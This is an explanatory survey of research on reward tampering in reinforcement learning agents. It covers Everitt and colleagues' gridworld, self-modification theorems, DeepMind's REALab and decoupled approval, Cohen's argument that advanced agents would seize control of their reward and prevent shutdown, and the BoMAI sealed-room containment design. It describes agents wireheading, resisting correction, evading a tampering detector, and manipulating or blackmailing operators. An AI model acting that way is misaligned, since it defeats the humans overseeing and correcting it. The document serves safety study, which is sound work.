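These limits matter less for AIXI, because its rewards can depend on the whole history. Wyeth and Hutter note that the usual theorems rely on assumptions about states that don't hold in their setting. For an agent with a finite lifetime, the environment could give no reward until the last step and then give u(a₁e₁…aₘeₘ). The expected total reward would equal the expected utility, so any utility over histories can be written as a reward.

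But some device in the environment would have to calculate and deliver that reward, so the agent would again have a motive to hijack it. For a utility over programs, the device would also need information that the agent can't perceive, such as where the vent leads.

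## A gridworld with a reward function the agent can change

Any reward or utility function has to be stored somewhere, and an agent that acts in the same world may be able to change it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compared several agent designs in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square tiles, where the agent can do this. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its designers want diamonds and no rocks in a goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks there.

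The agent actually receives

r = (diamond setting) · (diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting) · (rocks in the goal area).

Each setting is either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by stepping on a particular tile. The settings mistakenly start at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. A user stands on the agent's direct route and corrects both settings if the agent passes, but the agent can walk around the user.

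The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. If the goal area has room for all three, the reward per step is as follows.

| In the goal area | Initial settings | Settings corrected by the user | Both settings at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| The diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | −1 | 3 |

A standard reward maximiser pursues the reward of 3 by flipping the diamond setting, keeping away from the user and pushing everything into the goal area.

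### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram to work out what an agent of each design has reason to do. Squares stand for the agent's actions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into an action shows what information the agent has when it acts.

An agent can have reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to its reward. The gridworld has two kinds of path:

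action → positions of the rocks and diamonds → reward

action → settings → reward

The designers want the agent to earn reward by moving the rocks and diamonds, but the path through the settings gives it another way.

Some things can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions. The agent's only possible reason to influence such a thing is to make it more informative. For example, a robot might wipe its camera lens because a clear picture helps it choose better actions.

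A diagram can show that an agent has no reason to influence something, but it can't show that the agent does have a reason, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the diagram would still contain the path through the settings, but the agent would gain nothing by changing them.

A missing path rules out a motive however capable the agent is, so an observer can predict that the agent lacks the motive without working out its plans. But leaving out an arrow assumes something about the world, and the prediction can fail if that assumption is wrong.

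### Judging the future by the present reward function

Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet this problem, while designing the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. His solution was to have the agent evaluate its predicted future with the reward function it has now. If θₜ stands for the settings at step t, a standard agent at step k maximises the first of these sums and Schmidhuber's maximises the second:

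Σ R(sₜ; θₜ)

Σ R(sₜ; θₖ)

Both sums run over future steps t. The agent can't affect θₖ, because the present settings are already in place when it acts. At the start, it scores every possible future using the "initial settings" column of the table, so flipping a setting doesn't in itself raise the score.

However, at each later step the agent will use whatever settings it has by then, and a change-aware agent takes this into account when it plans. It predicts that if it passes the user and flips the diamond setting, it will later collect the diamond as well as the two rocks. Its present settings score the diamond at −1, so the total would be 1. If it leaves the settings alone, it will collect only the two rocks and score 2. It therefore walks round the user and collects the rocks.

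A change-blind agent plans as if it will always use its present settings. It also sets out to collect rocks, but has no reason to avoid the user and takes the direct route. The user corrects the settings, and from then on the agent collects diamonds, as the designers intended. It has no reason to seek correction either, so if the user stood in a far corner, it might never collect a diamond. (Everitt and colleagues call the two versions "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency.)

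Neither version gives the agent a motive to change its reward function just to get higher rewards. The change-aware agent also protects its function from accidental changes, but it resists correction as well. The change-blind agent accepts correction but doesn't guard against accidents, and it can waste effort pushing rocks into the goal area and later having to remove them.

The change-blind agent is simpler to compute because it compares plans under a single reward function. The change-aware agent works backwards from the last step and finds the best action for every combination of state and settings. Two settings with two values each make four combinations, so it has four times as many cases. Some analyses suggest that Q-learning may be naturally change-blind and that some variants of SARSA may be change-aware. SARSA is a similar algorithm that learns from the action the agent actually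 takes next.

At any single step, both agents are world-state utility agents, because they apply a fixed function to the predicted state of the grid. The change-aware agent tries to keep the same utility function, while the change-blind agent gets a new one whenever someone changes the settings.

### Why a rational agent keeps its utility function

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* had already studied the change-aware agent in 2016, under the name "realistic". In its model, the agent can also use each action to set the utility function it will use at the next step. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Like the realistic cleaning robot, it declines because its current utility function would score the result poorly.

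The proof considers an agent that acts optimally by its original utility function and could install a new policy. If the new policy would act worse by that function after some percept, installing it would lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent gives every percept a probability above zero. The agent therefore installs only policies that also act optimally by the original function, and the same argument applies to the next change.

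The earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The 2016 theorem holds without this assumption. An agent may still rewrite its code, for example to run faster, but the changes are harmless by its original standard.

The theorem doesn't rule out the agent hacking the chess program so that it appears to win, because that changes its percepts and not its utility function. The theorem also doesn't help if the designers chose the wrong function, since the agent will resist their attempts to replace it. If the function is supposed to change as the agent learns, the agent has a reason to stop learning. It may also remove any built-in exploration that lowers its expected utility.

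The result also depends on perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that self-modification can make an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially if the agent sometimes chooses a suboptimal action, has slightly wrong values, has an inaccurate world model or discounts the future incorrectly.

Discounting is one way this could happen. Suppose an agent overlooks any loss worth less than 0.01 today, and γ is 0.9 per day. It could accept a modification that leads to a loss of 0.1 after 22 days or a loss of 1 after 44 days, because both are worth slightly less than 0.01 today.

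### Changing goals to influence others

The 2016 theorem assumes that the agent's percepts don't depend on which utility function it has. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) point out in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that this assumption can fail if people or other machines can inspect the function. Their example is an AI that promises to reward Alice for her help.

Suppose the AI cares only about paperclips, Alice's help would produce 10 of them, and her promised reward would use up 3. Once Alice has helped, the AI would have more paperclips if it broke its promise. If Alice can read its code, she will expect this and refuse to help, so the AI will gain no paperclips. But if the AI first changes its utility function to give breaking a promise a very low utility, Alice will help and the AI will gain 7 paperclips, which makes the change worthwhile by its original utility function.

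Miller and colleagues list three conditions that probably cover most such cases. The agent must expect the change to leave it better off by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe at least part of the function. An agent might also change its function to make threats believable, resist blackmail or bargain. For example, two agents might have to agree how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them visibly hates receiving less than $80, the other will probably offer it $80, but if both have changed themselves in this way, they get nothing.

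These cases break the assumption about percepts, but they don't contradict the theorem's central argument, because the agent still judges each change by its current function. Everitt and colleagues similarly assume that the reward function is private and affects the world only through the agent's actions. They note that this assumption could fail if an agent changed its function to convince others that it would cooperate.

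An observer who knows an agent's original goal may therefore be unable to predict its later one. In another of the 2020 paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because they expect the extra thumbtacks to outweigh the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to eliminate paperclips, even though each change was an improvement by the standard it held at the time.

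How much an agent changes its goal depends on the other agents around it. An agent that is by far the most powerful has little reason to change its goal, but one with many closely matched rivals may eventually give up almost all of its original goal to survive.

Miller and colleagues think that if an agent wireheads, setting its own score to the maximum, then the score was already its goal and the designers were mistaken about what its goal was. This also describes the standard agent in the gridworld.

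### Tampering with what the reward function sees

So far, the reward function has received accurate information about the grid. In a second version, the agent and its reward function receive information about only four tiles, above and to the right of the agent. The reward depends on how many diamonds are visible in the goal area. The agent can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

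This is a limited form of the delusion box. Judging the future by the present reward function doesn't prevent it, because the present function also counts the fake diamonds.

One solution is a reward function that takes the whole history of actions and observations as input. In this grid, it could reward the agent only for taking one step up, walking right and then stopping, which gets the diamond into the goal area without any fakes. Everitt and colleagues point out that a suitable function always exists if some deterministic policy reliably does the task.

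But like the twitching robot's utility function, this one only describes a policy that the designers already have. A more useful function would have to account for every way the agent could fake success. The agent is still an observation-utility maximiser, so it matches a world-state utility agent only in the situations its designers have anticipated. A history-based function also can't prevent the agent from tampering with the function itself, because a function that has been replaced can't penalise the agent.

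Another solution, from *Model-based Utility Functions*, is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the state of the world. In the grid, the agent can clear its view by trying to add a fifth fake object. A model trained to predict future observations therefore has to track where the real diamond is, even while a fake one covers it. If the fakes were permanent, tracking the covered diamond would not improve the model's predictions.

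The drawback is that the reward function must be able to interpret the agent's beliefs. Suppose the model represents 90 per cent confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1). After more training, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. A change-aware agent may try to prevent this by stopping its model from changing, even if the change would improve its predictions. A change-blind agent has no such motive, so the designers have to keep the reward function up to date with the model.

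Under the paper's assumptions, a change-blind agent that gets its rewards from its beliefs has no incentive for either form of tampering. When observations are incomplete, belief-based reward is the gridworld design closest to a utility over world states, because the agent's beliefs are its only account of the parts of the world it can't see. The designers still have to choose the right reward function.

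### Learning the reward function

The change-blind agent accepts corrections but never plans for them. Everitt and colleagues also describe a direct learner, which treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. The agent's actions cannot change that fact. If the agent knows the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as it can and then collects diamonds.

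The designers of a direct learner have to specify how corrections relate to what the user wants. If they get this wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction or seek information in harmful ways, such as by interrogating the user.

Another kind of learner uses the settings that would have resulted from following a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Once it has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict those settings and collect diamonds without following the safe policy. But it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy. Both kinds of learner can need a lot of computation.

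Everitt and Hutter had earlier proposed value reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats the reward signal as evidence about the true utility function. A person observes the state and sends a reward equal to that state's true utility, but the agent may alter the signal before receiving it.

In the example, a chess-playing agent can stay in a neutral position or lose. It considers two possible utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. The first assigns −1 to losing, and the second assigns +1. The agent correctly treats the first as more likely, giving it a probability of 2/3.

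Without further restriction, the agent will lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. Only the second function gives a lost game a utility of 1, so the agent will become certain that losing is good. More generally, after receiving a reward r, the agent's average estimate of the utility is always r, which makes it equivalent to a reward maximiser.

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter give the agent two forecasts of its reward in each state. B(r | s) is the probability of receiving r, including the effects of any tampering. C(r | s) is the probability that the state's true utility is r, according to the agent's beliefs about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if the two forecasts agree in every state the action could lead to.

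If the agent loses and fixes its sensor at 1, the probability of a reward of 1 is 1 under B but only 1/3 under C, so the rule forbids this action. Losing without tampering is allowed, but its expected utility is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The agent therefore chooses the neutral position, which is worth 0.

Under this rule, the value of an action becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

summed over states s and possible utility functions u. The reward has disappeared, leaving a world-state utility agent that averages over the functions it considers possible. It can still learn from rewards, but it can't choose an action to push its beliefs in a particular direction. In the same way, seeing milk in a fridge should change someone's belief about whether it contains milk, but deciding to look should not.

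Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions. The reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the value-learning agent's rule limited it to states where the sensor was accurate.

The theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Designers would also have to make the two forecasts agree whenever the sensor is accurate. One possible utility function might value the sensor reading itself. No reward the agent could receive would be evidence against it, so an agent that gave it enough weight at the start might still tamper.

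### Rewards stored in movable blocks

In 2020 two DeepMind papers tested tampering in agents trained with neural networks. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks stores the reward. The agent can push or carry the blocks like other objects. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other also corrupts all later readings.

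In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also unlock a door by standing on a sensor and collect a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Agents trained on the stored reward usually ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) replaced the reward with approval, a supervisor's rating that already accounts for an action's long-term consequences. The agent maximises only the next rating (γ = 0), so it has no reason to go looking for the blocks. It still moved them when it happened to be close enough for this to raise the next rating.

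With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It performs one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. The blocks store the rating, so moving them can still corrupt it. But the corrupted rating usually applies to a different action from the one that moved the blocks.

Suppose an agent works half the time and moves a block half the time. The supervisor rates working at 1 and moving the block at 0, but moving the block adds 100 to the stored rating. With ordinary approval, the agent receives ratings of 1 for working and 100 for moving the block, which average 50.5. The earlier formula for policy gradients gives a push towards moving the block of ½ × (100 − 50.5) = 24.75.

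With decoupled approval, the agent moves the block in half the cases whichever action it asks about. Both ratings therefore rise by 50 on average, to 51 for working and 50 for moving the block. The push towards working is ½ × (51 − 50.5) = 0.25, the same as if the agent couldn't tamper.

An episode counted as tampering if the stored value was ever wrong by more than 10. The return is the average reward from the intended task.

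| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval with Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval with Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

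An agent whose reward was secure still disturbed the blocks in 6 per cent of episodes, although it had nothing to gain from doing so. A rate of 6 per cent is therefore not evidence of a motive to tamper.

The tampering detector was a neural network that lowered the reward and could end the episode. It caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46 per cent of episodes.

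The proof for decoupled approval assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. The proof would fail if an action could raise only its own rating, and Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real situations. They also assumed an accurate supervisor. In the experiments, the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true reward. A human supervisor would have to judge the consequences of actions the agent never took.

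Decoupled approval changes which actions training reinforces, but it doesn't give the agent a utility function over world states. The supervisor judges the consequences of the actions.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies Schmidhuber's idea to training. Before the agent learns from a new experience, the method forecasts how the agent would develop with and without it. The method scores both forecasts with a frozen copy of the agent's current value estimates and keeps the experience only if doing so doesn't lower the score. In gridworlds and simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way hacked their reward less and earned almost as much true reward as an agent trained on the true reward. But if the agent's current value estimates are wrong, the method could reject the experience needed to correct them.

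## A reward learner that cannot tell where its reward comes from, and a design meant to contain it

The planning agents in the gridworld knew how their reward was calculated, but an agent in an unfamiliar world has to learn this from experience. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that experience can never rule out the possibility that reward comes from the sending of the reward signal itself, which is the answer the agent's designers least want. In an article for The Decoder, they wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

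### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The box is always right, so the designers have correctly described what they want.

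The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. Reward might be the number the box shows (Cohen calls this the distal model) or the number the camera records (the proximal model). As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict the same rewards, so their relative weights never change.

The agent can distinguish between the two hypotheses by holding a card with a different number in front of the lens. The reward will match the card, which refutes the box hypothesis, because the agent's program treats whatever arrives through the camera as reward. No experiment can refute the camera hypothesis in the same way, because the box can affect the reward only through the camera.

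### What the test is worth

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.6 a day by improving the world and has 1,000 days left. It gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent and the box hypothesis 99 per cent. To test them with a card, it must give up one day's reward.

If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent could earn 1 a day by keeping a card that reads "1" in front of the lens. But people would remove the card and switch the agent off, so it would first have to make sure they couldn't. Suppose it has a plan for this that works nine times in ten and brings no reward at all if it fails. The plan is worth 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, while honest work is worth 600, so the gain is 300. The test is worthwhile if

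(probability of the camera hypothesis) × (gain if it is true) > (cost of the test).

The left side is 0.01 × 300 = 3, five times the right side, so the agent runs the test. Suppose the probability of receiving the card's number is 0.001 under the box hypothesis, because of a possible reading error, and 0.999 under the camera hypothesis. If the number arrives, one test raises the probability of the camera hypothesis from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent, and a second test with the same result raises it to 99.99 per cent.

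Small changes to the example reverse the decision.

| Change to the example | Expected gain from the test | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.6 | Test |
| Only 5 days left | 0.015 | 0.6 | Don't test |
| Camera hypothesis has a probability of one in a billion | 0.0000003 | 0.6 | Don't test |
| Plan works only half the time | 0 | 0.6 | Don't test |

In the last row, the plan is worth 500 and honest work is worth 600. The agent would keep working honestly even if it were certain that its reward came from the camera, so an observer could not distinguish it from an agent that believed its reward came from the box.

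### Six assumptions and the objections to them

In the interview, Cohen lists six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent, each of which supports one step of the argument:

1. It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Otherwise it might never think of the camera.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information, so it looks for a test.
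3. It doesn't start out regarding the camera hypothesis as far less likely than the box hypothesis. Otherwise the test wouldn't be worth its cost.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. Some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward. Without one, it has nothing to gain from the answer.
6. It can beat a less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win, so people can't stop it.

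Alex Turner, who worked on the theorems about keeping options open, has argued that training by reward need not produce an agent that tries to get reward, which would undermine the assumption about forming hypotheses. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out during the first few rounds what counts as success, using some observation as evidence. Any such observation reaches the agent through a physical process that the agent could interfere with. Cohen accepts that a system for one narrow task may manage without such reasoning, so the reply applies only to agents that have to keep learning what their goal is while they act.

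The interviewers also brought up evolution, which selected people for having descendants without making most of them care about this above all. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and acts only through real lives, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. By contrast, a training algorithm with a world model can also test policies in simulated situations.

Cohen himself designed an agent that is a counterexample to the assumption about rational planning. It considers several plausible world models and judges each action by the worst outcome any of them predicts. A novel action usually looks bad under at least one model, so the agent avoids it. When every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act, and it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Cohen defends the assumption by arguing that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will probably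 produce rational planners unless someone makes a special effort to prevent this.

Chess is the clearest exception to the assumption about starting probabilities. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning is much simpler than one that describes the Earth and a computer on it simulating a chess game. But an agent that does practical work in the world already has to understand computers and cameras, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

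One of the interviewers suggested showing the agent the card during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen imagines a button that marks a reward as invalid. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. This still fits all the data but is slightly more complicated. Cohen would like researchers to study whether many such additions could make the hypothesis too unlikely for the agent to consider.

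In the example, the test stops being worthwhile when the camera hypothesis has a probability below 0.6/300, or 1 in 500. If each extra bit in the hypothesis's description halves its probability, as in Solomonoff's prior, three more bits are enough to make the test not worth running. If the agent could run the test in passing, giving up only 0.001 of reward, it would take 12 more bits.

Whether a test is worthwhile depends on how many actions the agent has and how long it plans to go on earning reward. A chess program can only choose moves, so it is hard for it to devise an experiment on its own reward. Cohen also agrees that the assumption fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards. He expects other capable agents to find tests that sacrifice little reward, because they will have many more options.

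An agent may also be unable to gain lasting control. One interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and suggested that an agent could more easily change the number in its own memory. Cohen agrees that taking over the world is very hard, but thinks a way probably exists for an agent with a wide enough range of actions. He thinks changing the number wouldn't be enough, because people would notice and switch the agent off. The assumption that an agent could gain lasting control has the least support, because no proof or experiment backs it. In the example, the agent needs a plan with more than a 60 per cent chance of success.

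People could also use other AI systems as guards. Cohen replies that the guards would have the same motive to control their own rewards. The most capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. If the designers gave two agents opposite goals, he expects the balance would end as soon as one gained an advantage. Cohen assumes the guards are also far-sighted reward maximisers. A guard with a suitable utility function over world states would have a reason to refuse the offer.

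Cohen doubts that the argument applies to agents too weak to take over, because tampering would only get them switched off. The agents in REALab, the simulated world that stored rewards in movable blocks, tampered immediately, but nobody in that world could switch them off.

### Changing the evidence or the horizon

An agent can face the same ambiguity without a reward signal. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches what people do, infers their goal and then pursues it. Cohen points out that people's recorded actions usually do some good in the world and also cause human-like actions to appear in the machine's records. An agent that mistook the second effect for people's goal would try to control the records. Cohen thinks this hypothesis may be less plausible from the start than the camera hypothesis.

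Cohen would prefer developers to build only systems that imitate people, since no person has ever taken over the world. A compromise is to imitate people but choose among the best plans they might produce, like the planner that picks from the best 1 per cent of a trusted policy's plans. This depends on the imitation being accurate. Suppose the imitator gives some disastrous plans a combined probability of one in a million because it can't rule them out. If the agent picks from the best trillionth of plans, the disastrous ones could fill the whole selection.

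A short horizon also removes the motive for a long campaign to gain control. But if an agent cares only about the next hour and a clock marks the end of that hour, the agent may gain by breaking the clock. Cohen therefore thinks designers should ask how long the agent would take to break the clock, as well as how long it would take to seize power.

### BoMAI and its sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, had already combined a short horizon with a physical barrier. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI displays text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. BoMAI learns from all earlier episodes but plans only for the total reward of the current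 one.

If the operator presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the operator usually gives a reward of 0.7 per step. If BoMAI persuades the operator to leave after step 40, it loses 60 × 0.7 = 42 in reward. Nothing the operator does outside can make up for this loss, because all the rewards for that episode are already final. BoMAI therefore has nothing to gain from power over the outside world.

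An appendix to Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's 2019 preprint, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how to build the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between each box and the next. A metal cage around the outer box blocks radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room. The design limits how much information can escape but doesn't reduce it to zero. It also relies on assumptions about physics, for example that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only their body and clothes.

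### A preference for models that need little memory

Even in a perfect room, BoMAI could be wrong about where its reward comes from. It might believe its reward is the number the operator enters, or the number stored in the computer's memory. Both hypotheses fit the data if nobody has tampered with the memory. If it believed the second, BoMAI might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change the stored number.

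The room removes the path from BoMAI's actions through the outside world to the current episode's rewards, so a causal influence diagram of the real situation shows no incentive for this trick. But BoMAI acts on its beliefs about the situation. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) concludes that a diagram with the right properties does not by itself guarantee good behaviour.

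BoMAI's prior is meant to make it choose the right hypothesis. Like Hibbard's agent, BoMAI plans with the single most probable world model. Each model is a program that has ℓ cells of working memory during an episode and an unlimited amount between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to

β^ℓ,

where β is a number between 0 and 1, along with a factor that depends on the program. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen during an episode and working out what has happened there afterwards. If a model makes the current rewards depend on events outside, it has to keep track of those events with its limited memory.

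Suppose a model of the room alone needs 1,000 cells and one that also includes the outside world needs 1,010. If they are otherwise equal, the larger model has 1/1,024 of the smaller one's weight when β is ½, and one ten-billionth when β is 1/10. The 2021 paper also counts a program's internal states towards its memory, because a program can use them to store information. Doubling the number of states counts the same as adding one cell.

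To learn safely, BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor choose all its actions for an episode. Before each episode, it calculates how much information it expects to gain from the mentor taking over, both about the world and about how the mentor behaves. The probability that the mentor takes over is proportional to this expected gain, capped at 1.

### The theorem and its conditions

Cohen and colleagues call a world model "benign" if the rewards it predicts correspond to something real that doesn't depend on how the current episode's actions affect the outside world. Their main safety theorem is

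lim(β→0) P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) = 1.

In other words, designers can make this outcome as likely as they want, short of certainty, by choosing a small enough β. The theorem has several conditions:

- BoMAI gives some prior weight to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy, and its prior has finite entropy, a measure of its total uncertainty.
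- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does.
- The room works as intended, and nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

The proof shows that, with a small β, BoMAI eventually stops choosing models that need more memory than the true one. If the true model starts with more than 100 times the combined weight of all the larger models, the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to one of them forever is below 1 per cent. The models BoMAI chooses also become accurate about the results of its behaviour. Under the memory condition, any model that is accurate but not benign is one of the larger ones, so BoMAI eventually stops choosing it.

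The memory condition is plausible because describing a room and the world outside takes more information than describing the room alone. But an almost accurate model might simplify the room and use the memory saved to represent the outside world. The condition rules this out by assumption.

As preliminary evidence, the 2021 paper compares neural networks that performed well on ten simulated control tasks. It uses network width as a measure of memory and the number of variables in a task as a measure of the environment's size. Networks needed a width of 8 for a task with 3 variables and 1,600 for one with 24. The pattern is uneven, since another task with 24 variables required only 400 and one with 2 required 20. Cohen and colleagues say a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

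They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, while relying on the mentor less and less. If p is the probability that the mentor takes over in a given episode, the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite. For example, p could be 1/i in episode i, in which case the mentor would control, on average, about 14 of the first million episodes.

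Neither result gives a practical timescale. The proven limit on the sum of p² is inversely proportional to the prior weight of the true environment, and a stronger memory penalty reduces that weight too. If the true model needs 1,000 cells, lowering β from ½ to 1/10 reduces the memory-penalty factor in its weight from about 10⁻³⁰¹ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A stronger penalty therefore makes the safety result more certain but allows the mentor's involvement to last much longer.

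The theorem also doesn't cover BoMAI's behaviour before it settles on benign models. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it will be safe then too, because it will soon learn that opening the door ends its reward. They expect it to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

### What BoMAI can still do to the operator

An observer who accepts the conditions can predict that BoMAI will eventually stop trying to influence the outside world, but not that its answers will be true. The operator's judgement helps determine its reward, so BoMAI still has a motive to manipulate the operator. If someone asks it to solve a problem, it gets the most reward by giving the most convincing solution, which may not be correct.

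Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of failure safe, because people can discover the mistake later and try again. For example, the operators could ask for a proposal in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next. In a variant, two agents in the same room argue for opposite answers to a question, and both lose if the door opens early.

"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" treats blackmail as a more serious concern. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. But it can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, so the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing. This works only if the operator recognises the threat and can resist it.

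### Well defined but intractable

Cohen and colleagues describe BoMAI's algorithm as "well-defined but intractable". It is well defined because formulas specify its beliefs, its plans and the probability that the mentor takes over. The formulas let the researchers prove theorems about the algorithm, which they couldn't do for an informal idea such as "future AI".

BoMAI is intractable mainly because its beliefs have to include the true environment, so it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives. Planning would be intractable even with a single model. If each message has 100 characters from an alphabet of 30, there are about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ possible messages at every step. The full version also appears to be uncomputable, like AIXI, because a program in its model class can run forever between episodes.

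Cohen and colleagues compare BoMAI to minimax, which searches every possible line of play and came before practical game-playing programs. They hope that designers can add BoMAI's safety features to a practical general agent once one exists, but say that this would need its own analysis.

The proof suggests that, to keep the guarantee, a version using less compute would still need a secure room and would have to optimise reward only within the current episode. Training a network on separate episodes doesn't ensure that it ignores later ones. The agent's smaller class of models would have to include a benign one that predicts the room accurately. Even with an only approximate search, every accurate model it could find that isn't benign would have to score worse than a benign one it could find. The mentor would also have to demonstrate enough for the agent to learn what it needs.

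Designers could inspect the room and set the length of an episode. It would be much harder to check whether the agent had learned a benign model, because the rival hypotheses about the source of its reward make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the memory.

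## Language models trained by reward

BoMAI exists only as a set of formulas, but developers already train large language models by reward. A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. The developers then give it tasks, and its answers are scored by a person, another model or a program, such as a set of tests for computer code. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This makes the model a reward-trained learner, but it may or may not have learned to pursue reward.

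### Reward as an update

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that systems trained by reward will not, in general, make reward their main goal. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without doing the task than do the task unrewarded. A person with this preference would choose the brain's response to pizza over the pizza. In Turner's view, reward changes a network's parameters but need not become the network's goal.

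Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was doing beforehand, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button changes its parameters. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. Its training never reinforced a wish for the button, just as the cleaning robot that never tried the cloth was never reinforced for covering its sensor. The robot can also predict that pressing the button would train it to press more and tidy less. If it wants the rubbish in the bin, it will leave the button alone, for the same reason that the change-aware agent in the gridworld protected its reward function.

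Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward. This is a reply to the common objection that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce systems that want reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room. A robot that wants reward, one that wants to reach the goal and one that wants to reach red objects would all earn the same score.

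A learner that tried everything would end up maximising reward. Turner points out that such a learner would cross the world for cocaine if it were rewarding enough, and that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

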